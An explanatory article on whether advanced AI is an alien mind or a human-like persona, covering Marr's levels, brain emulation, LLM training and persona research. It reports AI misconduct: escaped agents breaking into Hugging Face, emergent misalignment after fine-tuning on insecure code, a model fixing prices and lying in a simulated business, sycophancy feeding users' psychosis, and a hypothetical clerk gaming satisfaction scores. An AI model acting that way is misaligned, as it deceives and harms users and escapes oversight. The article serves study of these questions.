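# Will advanced AI be a non-human intelligence or a copy of human cognition?

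## What counts as copying human cognition

Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will reach the results of human reasoning by its own methods or think much as people do, because it learned from what people wrote. Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. A neural network is a web of simple numerical units whose connection strengths are adjusted by a training program. Developers usually train language models further to work as assistants or agents, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. The answer affects how well human psychology can help predict what these systems will do, whether they could surpass people at everything, and what would be left for people to do if they did.

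In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He then raised an objection to his own proposal, that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong and did not refute it. He answered only that it need not trouble anyone if someone can build a machine that plays the game well. This answer doesn't cover a machine that fails the game, which might still think in a way the game cannot detect.

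Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher, broadened the idea in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that this space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. The size of the space does not determine which minds engineers will build. But the idea of a space replaces a vague question with a more specific one, how close these machines are to the human region, and answering it requires a measure of distance.

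### Marr's three levels

To compare a system with human cognition, cognitive scientists usually use a framework from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) applies these levels to AI. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why it solves that problem. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs and results. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of a program running on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand.

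To add 47 and 38 on paper, most people write one number under the other and work from the right. Since 7 and 8 make 15, they write 5 and carry 1. Then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 85. In their heads, many people instead round 38 up to 40, get 87, and take away 2. A typical pocket calculator stores each decimal digit as a pattern of four on-off signals and adds digit by digit from the right, with a carry.

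All three solve the same problem, so they match at the computational level. The calculator also follows much the same procedure as the person with the pencil, although it runs on silicon rather than nerve cells. Without the pencil, the same person uses the same brain but follows a different procedure. A match at one level therefore doesn't guarantee a match at the next.

Wrong answers can reveal these differences in procedure, which right answers hide. Someone who forgets to carry gets 75, while someone who rounds up and then adds the 2 instead of subtracting it gets 89. In his work on vision, Marr likewise used the principle that procedures which agree under ordinary conditions tend to fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits.

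In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the hidden player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721, and a person who forgot to carry from the tens to the hundreds would get exactly the printed answer. A machine that had to pass for a person would need to reproduce both the delay and the mistake, but it could do so with a timer and a rule for changing one digit, without ever forgetting to carry. Its behaviour can therefore match a person's, mistakes included, while its procedure differs, though the match would be harder to maintain over thousands of sums.

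### Four senses of "copy"

Marr's levels suggest that people who call one system a copy of another may mean that it shows the same outward behaviour, follows the same procedure, or has the same machinery. In a fourth, historical sense, which Marr's scheme leaves out, a copy takes its form from the original, as a plaster cast does from a face. The table applies all four senses to three familiar or imagined cases.

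| Case | Same behaviour? | Same procedure? | Same machinery? | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, beside a bird | Partly: both fly, but an airliner cannot perch | Partly: wings give both lift, but only the bird flaps for thrust | No | No: engineers studied birds, then designed by calculation and trial |
| Pocket calculator, beside a person adding | Yes in the totals, no in speed and slips | Yes beside the paper method, no beside rounding in the head | No | Partly: engineers built in a rule that people already used |
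| Whole-brain emulation, beside the brain it came from | Yes, if it works | Yes | At one remove: software reproduces the cells and connections | Yes: it comes from measurements of that brain |

Birds and aeroplanes differ in almost every part, but both must obey the same aerodynamics. This makes the aeroplane, the usual example of a machine that does a natural thing unnaturally, less clear than it seems. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses bird flight to make the point that, at the computational level, much of what a flying thing is like follows from the problem of flight, whatever is flying.

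How much of a person a system copies matters, as well as the level at which it copies. Ordinary computing began as a deliberate copy of human procedure. Turing described digital computers as machines for doing what a "human computer" did, which in 1950 still meant a clerk who calculated by fixed rules. To make a machine mimic the clerk, he wrote, one has to ask the clerk how the work is done and translate the answer into instructions. Nobody regards a calculator as human-like because of this, since it copies such a small part of a person.

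"Same machinery" also needs some care. Turing warned against attaching importance to the fact that brains and computers both use electricity. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer was entirely mechanical, yet equivalent to an electrical one in everything but speed. Turing recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead. The "neural" in "neural network" calls for the same caution. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, splits Marr's implementation level into three: the causal structure inside the system, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its surroundings. A brain model on a server might match a person's causal structure but have no metabolism or body.

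### Whole-brain emulation

Even with that reservation, an emulation is the one clear case of a copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which matches its target's outputs by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail, from a simulation, which can match the outputs through any internal process.

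Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

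To build an emulation, researchers would first record the activity of the living brain, ideally cell by cell, and stimulate particular cells to see what each one does. After the subject died, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image these under a microscope, and trace every cell and connection to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome. They would then build a computer model from that diagram, adjust it until its activity matched the recordings, connect it to a real or simulated body, and compare its behaviour with the subject's.

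Efforts to copy a nervous system have so far made progress only in small animals. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, Zanichelli and colleagues list about ten connectomes, recordings that cover roughly half of the nervous system's cells, and models in simulated bodies that reproduce some basic behaviours. The adult fruit fly has complete connectomes, and models based on them have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest such piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in it.

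The estimated cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Recording neural activity looks harder. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously and individually in any species, and physical limits make this extremely difficult in mammals. Large computing clusters have already run simulations near the scale of the human brain, but with highly simplified cells. Data is scarcer than computing power, and there is no settled view of which biological details an emulation has to include. A working human emulation could run in many copies, with drastic effects on wages, but in 2026 it exists only as a proposal.

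### How developers make a language model

Developers make a language model from a neural network and a very large body of text, not from a scan of a brain. The network's parameters (its connection strengths, which number in the billions or more) start with random values. Most of the text is human writing, such as web pages, books and computer code.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program splits text into short pieces called tokens and feeds a stretch of them to the network, which assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process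 over trillions of tokens.

Throughout training, the network learns to predict what people wrote. How they came to write it affects training only to the extent that it left traces in the text. This is the diary problem on a vast scale, except that the text comes from a great many people and often includes their reasoning as well as their conclusions. Much of the dispute is about whether a network can predict this text well without reproducing some of the thinking behind it.

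Pretraining produces a network that continues any text plausibly. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with five more questions. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the network into an assistant or agent. Developers usually start by training the network to predict example replies written by people or, increasingly, by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. Sometimes people compare pairs of replies, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Sometimes a program determines the reward by checking a mathematical answer against the known result or by running the model's code through tests. The model writes many attempts at a problem, often including a chain of thought, which is intermediate text written before the answer. Training then makes everything the model wrote in successful attempts more probable.

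Each stage of training uses human material differently. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate human text directly, and it later imitates example conversations, which people may also have written. Preference training uses people's judgements of replies but does not give the model a human reply to imitate. When a program checks the answers, people may still set the problems and write the tests, but an attempt that passes is rewarded whether or not any person would have solved the problem that way. The attempts still come from a network that human text has already shaped.

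The finished system is strange to analyse with Marr's levels. Its developers know the hardware and the training objective they chose, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recommends reasoning from that objective to the system's behaviour. But nobody chose the procedure in between, because an automatic process set the parameters. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that the number of parameters makes it hard to work out what procedure they carry out. Even for two-digit sums, researchers have had to find the procedure by experiment. Turing allowed for something like this in his definition of a machine, which he wanted to include one that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was "largely experimental".

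Because the middle level is so hard to observe, four positions can coexist. One is that advanced AI will be a different kind of mind, able to do what people do by methods people don't use. Another is that language models acquire a human-like character from the text they learn to predict, and keep much of it through later training. A third is that capable learners, including brains and machines, come to represent the world in similar ways because it is the same world. The fourth is that language models are not minds of any kind, and reproduce the forms of human language without the thinking.

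## The case that AI is a different kind of mind

People who expect advanced AI to be a different kind of mind usually reason from how it comes into being. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a mind can do, and what it wants, depend on what the process that produced it selected for.
2. Evolution selected animals for one set of things, and training selects language models for another.
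3. So language models will differ from animals, people included, in their abilities and their motives.

"Selection" here covers both natural selection, which keeps the variants that leave more descendants, and training, which keeps the changes to a network that lower its penalty or raise its reward. Over many rounds, helpful traits accumulate and harmful ones disappear. That makes the opening premise plausible, but selection can favour a result without determining how the mind achieves it. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but someone adding up a restaurant bill isn't thinking about descendants.

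The blogger Scott Alexander applies this to language models in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He writes that next-token prediction shaped the model, but that its internal processing probably looks like a model of the world, as a person's does. He cites a team at Anthropic that studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The team found that the network represents features of the task as positions along coiled curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates those curves, whereas a typist would look at the margin. A system can therefore have a model of the world and still work through very odd steps, and nobody could have predicted either from the training objective.

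### Karpathy's animals and ghosts

The second premise depends on what each process selected for, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, lists in his November 2025 blog post *The space of minds*. In his account, animals evolved in a dangerous world with bodies that could die, so they acquired a drive to preserve themselves and keep their internal state steady. Natural selection also gave them drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction, and built-in responses of fear, anger and disgust. Social life also shaped them, and much of the brain's capacity goes to bonding, forming alliances and working out what others are thinking. The need to balance trying new things against using what already works produced curiosity, fun and play.

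Other pressures shape language models, in a process Karpathy describes as commercial evolution. Most of the training signal, he writes, comes from imitating human text, which produces a "shape shifter" that can continue any kind of writing in its data. In his account, reinforcement learning on sets of problems then gives the model an urge to guess what the task is and collect the reward. Companies also test versions of a model on large numbers of users and favour the ones that bring people back every day. Karpathy says the model "deeply craves an upvote", and he thinks this selection produces flattery.

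He also mentions that brains and computer chips are different hardware and learn by different algorithms. An animal learns continuously throughout its life, while a model starts each session from fixed parameters, processes some tokens and stops. But he ranks the difference in objective above all of these because it "dictates asymptotics", which presumably means it determines where each process ends up if it runs long enough.

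Karpathy also uses the difference to explain why language models have such uneven abilities. An animal faces many tasks, and failing at any one of them can kill it, so evolution pushes towards general competence. A model faces no such threat when it miscounts the letter *r* in "strawberry", a well-known early mistake. This explanation is only partly convincing. People are also bad at tasks that didn't affect their ancestors' survival, such as multiplying six-digit numbers in their heads. And the strawberry mistake has a more direct cause, since the network receives tokens, which often span several letters, instead of individual letters. Karpathy's comparison explains which tasks each kind of mind is good at better than it explains why one kind should be more general.

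The month before, Karpathy (2025) had proposed a name for these systems in the post *Animals vs Ghosts*. He was responding to a podcast interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wants machines to learn from their own experience of the world, as animals seem to. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises Karpathy's reply that animals don't learn that way from nothing, because evolution shaped many of their abilities before they were born. Language models have no such ancestry, and developers instead distil them from humanity's documents, producing imperfect replicas of people that Karpathy calls ghosts. He suggests that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds. He leaves open whether developers will make ghosts more like animals over time or let them drift further away.

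### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more concerned with the consequences of the difference. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September, describes AI as "grown more than designed" because training sets a network's parameters automatically. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the network, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but they cannot fully describe how the whole network works. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and admits that the results sometimes surprise the company.

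Pachocki then writes that the resulting intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". An AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people in enough abilities, without matching them in all. A system that can break into most computer networks could do enormous damage even if it couldn't do simple physical tasks such as cooking. Anyone who waits for AI to equal people at everything before taking it seriously will wait too long. Pachocki adds that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others, and that each further ability in which AI overtakes people makes its overall capability harder to judge.

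He also argues that because machine intelligence comes from such a different process, developers can't assume it will follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. He distinguishes two kinds of alignment that developers want. An AI with *goal alignment* tries to accomplish the goal someone sets for it. An AI with *value alignment* holds general principles and acts reasonably on them even when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar.

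Pachocki's example is the 2026 attack in which agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents obeyed a ban on social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), but they took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what training had taught them in other settings. A person who understood why tricking Hugging Face's staff was wrong would presumably also see that breaking into its systems was wrong.

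Some people also keep one rule while breaking related ones, such as a burglar who refuses to hurt anyone. The incident shows that the agents' principles carried over to some situations but not others. Pachocki does not compare this pattern with how people behave under similar pressure, which would be needed to show that it is non-human. His claim is also more cautious than his title. He says developers "cannot assume" human-like generalisation, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who relies on it but does not predict that it will fail.

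### Three claims inside "alien"

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on neural networks, also describes AI as alien. "Now we're creating alien beings," he told the *Guardian* in an interview published on 13 October 2026, adding that people have only a couple of years to adapt. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the remark and Hinton's reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Their dispute is about forecasts, especially Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and doesn't address what kind of mind AI is.

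The phrase was at least a year old, since Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) records a session with Hinton under that title. But in June 2026, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, Hinton had said almost the opposite, that non-biological things can be "other beings like us" and that today's models are already conscious. The two views are compatible only if "alien" and "like us" describe different aspects of AI.

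Calling an AI system "alien" can mean at least three things: that it has a strange mix of abilities, that its values lead it to behave in unfamiliar ways in new situations, or that nobody can fully understand it. Pachocki makes all three claims in one essay, but each could be true while the other two were false, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

A pocket calculator has a strange mix of abilities, since it is better than any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else. But engineers understand every circuit in it, and it has no values that could go wrong.

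A mind can be hard to explain without being alien, as Pachocki's own comparison with neuroscience illustrates. Nobody fully understands the human brain, yet its abilities and values are human by definition.

We have to imagine an AI that is strange only in its values. Suppose programmers wrote a software clerk line by line, gave it the strengths and weaknesses of an ordinary clerk, and made its only aim to raise the satisfaction scores that customers enter. It would help customers in a normal office, but if it got access to the database, it would change the scores. Its abilities would be familiar and its programmers would know exactly why it did this, but few human clerks who cared about satisfying customers would think that meant editing a number.

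So none of these claims entails another, but in practice the problems they describe make each other worse. If developers could read a system's aims directly, strange values would be much easier to catch. Since they mostly can't, they have to judge from behaviour, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the system may have an ability that no one thought to test.

Even strange values need not be hostile. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports Hinton's hope that developers can make AI "really care about us", as a mother cares for a child weaker than she is. Nobody has a reliable way to do this. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions how much human-likeness matters for safety. He accepts that alien motives would be a problem in a system that pursued long-term aims with extreme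 force. But human-like motives with small flaws would be a problem there too, and he argues that developers don't need to build such a system. If he is right, how forcefully an AI pursues its aims matters at least as much as how human those aims are.

### The objection from human text

The main objection to the view that AI is a different kind of mind is that language models learn from human writing, which records human thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answer this objection in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

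In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. She would become very good at drunken talk, but she wouldn't become drunk. They then imagine someone repeatedly adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a network. An adjustment that made her drunk would worsen her predictions, because she would be muddled and might confuse one customer with another, so the adjuster would learn to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predicting many different people is a different job from being one of them.

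Some who make this case anticipate the objection that people predict anger partly by feeling a little of it, so a language model might too. They reply that people can do this because human brains share a structure, which lets one person's brain serve as a template for another's. A language model, they argue, starts with nothing in common with the people it predicts. It also has to keep track of many possible continuations, which is unlike living through one of them. They don't rule out a machine with human-like mental states, but they don't expect this kind of training to produce them by default.

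*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that a system can predict a process well without resembling it. A programmer can work out what a short program will print without translating it into machine instructions and executing them one at a time, as the computer does. The post also discusses whether a language model that aliens trained on their own internet would think more like the aliens or more like a model trained on human text. One commenter answered with a long list of studies that find similarities between language models and human brains. The post's author replied that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, and are weaker evidence about human thinking as a whole.

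Drunkenness is a convenient example for Yudkowsky and Soares because it makes people worse at nearly everything, including prediction. Other human states and skills may help with prediction. For example, the best way for a network to predict the text that follows "the sum of 34957 and 70764 is" is to work out the sum. It then matches a competent person at Marr's computational level (what is computed), though perhaps not at the algorithmic level (how it is computed). The template argument also has a gap. A network shares no structure with people when training starts, but after trillions of tokens it may have built something that works enough like anger to help it predict angry people. Finding out whether it has requires experiments, because the actress analogy can't settle the question.

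Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that knowing about a value differs from acting on it. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, they argue that a model can learn everything about the word "kindness" that helps it predict text without pursuing what people mean by it. As evidence of stranger drives, they cite ChatGPT's record of drawing mentally unwell users deeper into psychosis. That behaviour is alarming but not obviously alien. The pressure to win users' approval that Karpathy describes would explain it, and human flatterers also tell people what they want to hear.

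The argument about upbringing is stronger. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* points out that a child's response to kindness or to a lecture depends on a brain that evolution has already prepared to respond this way. By the paper's account, Soviet efforts to raise perfectly selfless citizens failed because human nature was less malleable than the planners thought. A network with a different architecture and origin could learn quite different lessons from the same treatment.

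Karpathy concedes much of the objection. He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but admits that the contact is "muddled and confusing" because the models remain rooted in animal intelligence through the human artefacts they have digested. This weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. He says that most of the training signal comes from imitating human text, and the people who wrote that text had bodies, rivals and children. A network can hardly predict a jealous letter or a peace negotiation well without encoding something about jealousy or bargaining, so the pressures that shaped animals also shape the network indirectly. The pressures on language models differ most from those on animals in the training that developers add to imitation, which is based on task rewards and user approval.

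Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, since the actress in their analogy knows a great deal about drunkenness without being drunk. But they would deny that what a model encodes about people also drives its behavior. Researchers who think a language model takes on a human-like persona believe it does.

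## The case that AI inherits a human-like character

In Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy, the network is an actress, and people who use ChatGPT or Claude meet only the character she plays. That character's traits affect what the system does, whatever the network itself is like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, builds a theory of AI assistants on this distinction between the network and the character.

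### How a text predictor acquires a character

The theory starts from pretraining. To predict what comes next in a story, a network has to keep track of the people in it. For example, a version of Claude completed a passage before any post-training in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants it too, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write such a passage, the network needs some model of what Linda believes, what David wants and what he is hiding. By the end of pretraining, the network can simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots, which Marks and colleagues call personas.

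Post-training then works on one of these characters, the "Assistant". Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and the Assistant, and the network writes the Assistant's lines. It can do this roughly even before post-training, by predicting what a helpful assistant would write. On this theory, post-training determines what sort of character the Assistant is, and Marks and colleagues think it does this mostly by selecting and refining traits the network could already simulate.

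*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) does not claim the idea as its own. It recounts that Andreas argued in 2022 that language models learn to model the agents who produced their training text, and that a prompt selects one of those agents. The same year, the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay that describes the network as a simulator and the assistant as one of many characters it can run. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is role-playing, and that much of its apparent pursuit of goals comes from the role.

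The claim of human-likeness applies to the character, not the network. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose beliefs and goals people can discuss although he isn't real. A network that finds the end of a line by rotating coiled curves could still produce a character who worries about deadlines. So the theory is compatible with much of what Pachocki writes about how strange networks are, but it conflicts with his warning that developers can't assume human-like generalisation, because it predicts that the Assistant will generalise roughly as a person with its traits would.

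### What the Assistant learns from bad code

Suppose training teaches a network to give the reply *y* to the request *x*. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would write *y* there, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character. In its strictest form, which they think is somewhat too strong, this treats training as Bayesian updating over possible characters *c*:

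*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) × *P*(*c*)

A character becomes more probable after a reply that it was more likely than the others to give. Suppose the network starts by assigning a probability of 1% to a saboteur and 99% to an honest programmer. The saboteur leaves a security hole in 90% of programs, and the honest programmer does so in 10%. One program with a hole raises the saboteur's probability to about 8%, and three in a row raise it to about 88%.

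Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned (briefly trained further) finished assistants on 6,000 coding tasks in which the reply contained a security hole. The models then sometimes produced answers that praised dictators or recommended crimes, even when the questions had nothing to do with code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions Betley's team had selected, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

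As a control, Betley's team used the same flawed code but had the user request it for a security course. The broad malice largely disappeared. An honest programmer and a saboteur would now both write the flawed code, so under the formula, writing it is no longer evidence of a saboteur. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. They also cite a case in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

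A sceptic could answer that most people who leave holes in their code are careless rather than malicious. If the network also allows for a harmless bungler who leaves holes 90% of the time, each flawed program is equally strong evidence for the bungler and the saboteur. If Betley's models had merely become sloppy, the theory could have explained that too. The control is therefore important because it keeps the code the same and changes only the apparent motive.

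But the control doesn't always work. When Nadaf trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on both sets of code, a second model judged 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The difference that Betley's team had found was missing, or even reversed. The first training step did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code was insecure than when the same code was presented as educational. One small model with low rates of misalignment can't overturn the original result, but it does show a weakness in the evidence the theory relies on most.

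The effect doesn't require bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also by using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspected that training was drawing on something already present in the model. A "bad boy persona" also appeared in some of the models' chains of thought.

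### Finding the character inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for features that control misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down GPT-4o's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 2.1 million features, they tested 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on bad data. They tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to the network's activity while it writes. Ten features had especially strong control over misalignment. Adding the strongest to the ordinary GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better.

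Wang and colleagues named that feature the "toxic persona" because, in pretraining text, it is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code cut the misaligned answers to 0.1%. Such an easy reversal makes more sense if the earlier training had shifted the model towards a different character, rather than building new motives from nothing.

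Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made a similar search in four open models. They steered single features and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time from previously well-behaved models. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

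Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that the approach extends to other traits. As Marks and colleagues describe that work, "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up each correspond to a direction in the network's activity, called a persona vector. Adding the vector to that activity produces the trait. Activity also shifts along the same vector when a prompt or training brings out the trait. A prompt doesn't change the network's parameters, so it can only bring out a character the network can already produce. If training shifts activity along the same vector, it may do much the same thing more permanently.

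The most direct evidence about the Assistant itself comes from *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, asking every question under five different instructions for the role. They then averaged the network's activity over the answers in each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was close to the sober end. The roles' positions along this direction were similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

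Lu and colleagues then tested whether post-training had created this "Assistant axis". They took the axis from finished versions of two models, Gemma and Llama, and used it to steer the versions that had only been pretrained. When the pretrained models continued the phrase "My job is to", steering towards the Assistant made them write more about being therapists or consultants and less about religious callings. This suggests that the Assistant was a helpful human professional before post-training made it an AI. Because the axis came from the finished models, this experiment alone can't show that it was already one of the main ways characters differed in the pretrained models. Lu and colleagues also repeated the mapping on pretrained Gemma and found almost the same directions, though they used answers that the finished model had written.

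They also found that post-training ties the model only loosely to this character. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. They drifted away when the simulated user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model had drifted, the more often it gave harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance wasn't the only factor, because models gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel, though both roles are about equally far from the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues kept the models' activity within its normal range on the axis, harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious role fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

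These experiments bear on whether a network that knows about a trait will also act on it. When researchers add the pattern that encodes a villain's speech in a story, the Assistant behaves like a villain. In this case, what the network learned about people drives its behaviour, but it doesn't follow that this is true of everything the network does. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find features left over from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards the older features.

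### When the acting is bad

Some behaviour doesn't fit any plausible character. Models that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A model can also contradict itself about a simple sum within one reply, which people rarely do. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, answered that it was incorrect, and in the next sentence apologised and called it correct.

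Marks and colleagues list these cases themselves and reply that the network is trying to play the Assistant but doing it badly. They imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the number to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message would be a problem for the theory, because then the author would be doing something other than portraying the character. They attribute most strange mistakes, including the miscount in "strawberry", to ignorance. For 3 + 5 = 8, they suggest that the network has learned inconsistent things about the Assistant, namely that it knows arithmetic and that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

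This is a reasonable reply, but it has a cost. If human-like mistakes support the theory and other mistakes only reveal a poor actor, then mistakes can never count against it, and even systematic comparisons of human and model errors would leave it standing. Other observations could still damage it:

- The network shows a strange behaviour that it is clearly able to avoid, and the behaviour serves an end that no plausible character would have. The coded message is an example.
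- Training moves the Assistant the wrong way, so that harmless replies make it cruel or flawed code makes it malicious even when the user asked for the flaws. Nadaf's reversed control is a mild case.
- The features that drive misbehaviour turn out to be new, with no counterpart in the pretrained network.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that a model can describe itself as aligned and still give harmful answers. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every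 time. Yet in ten attempts at each test question, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively.

A hypocrite would behave like that, and hypocrisy is a very human trait. But the theory doesn't predict which data will produce an open villain and which a hypocrite. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a partly different explanation, that harmful training erodes the network's ability to tell characters apart. After such training, models answering questionnaires in a given role chose more extreme ratings and were less consistent across attempts. To the extent that this happens, the model has become worse at playing characters in general, more than it has taken on a bad one.

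### Does the network have aims of its own?

AI systems already pursue goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profit while running a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues leave open whether all such goals belong to the Assistant.

Two extreme views differ on whether the network has aims of its own. On one, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. The network has no aims, so every aim belongs to some character. On the other, the network is a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, which wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. The two views differ mainly outside everyday use.

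| Situation | If every aim belongs to a character | If the network has its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | The Assistant's traits explain the behaviour | They appear to, for as long as the mask is useful |
| Text outside any dialogue with the Assistant | Plain prediction, perhaps coloured by the Assistant's traits | The same aims appear whoever is speaking |
| Very unfamiliar situations | Behaviour still resembles some character's, good or bad | The network may drop the mask and pursue unrecognisable aims |
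| An Assistant with good aims | The system's aims are good | The network may still override them |

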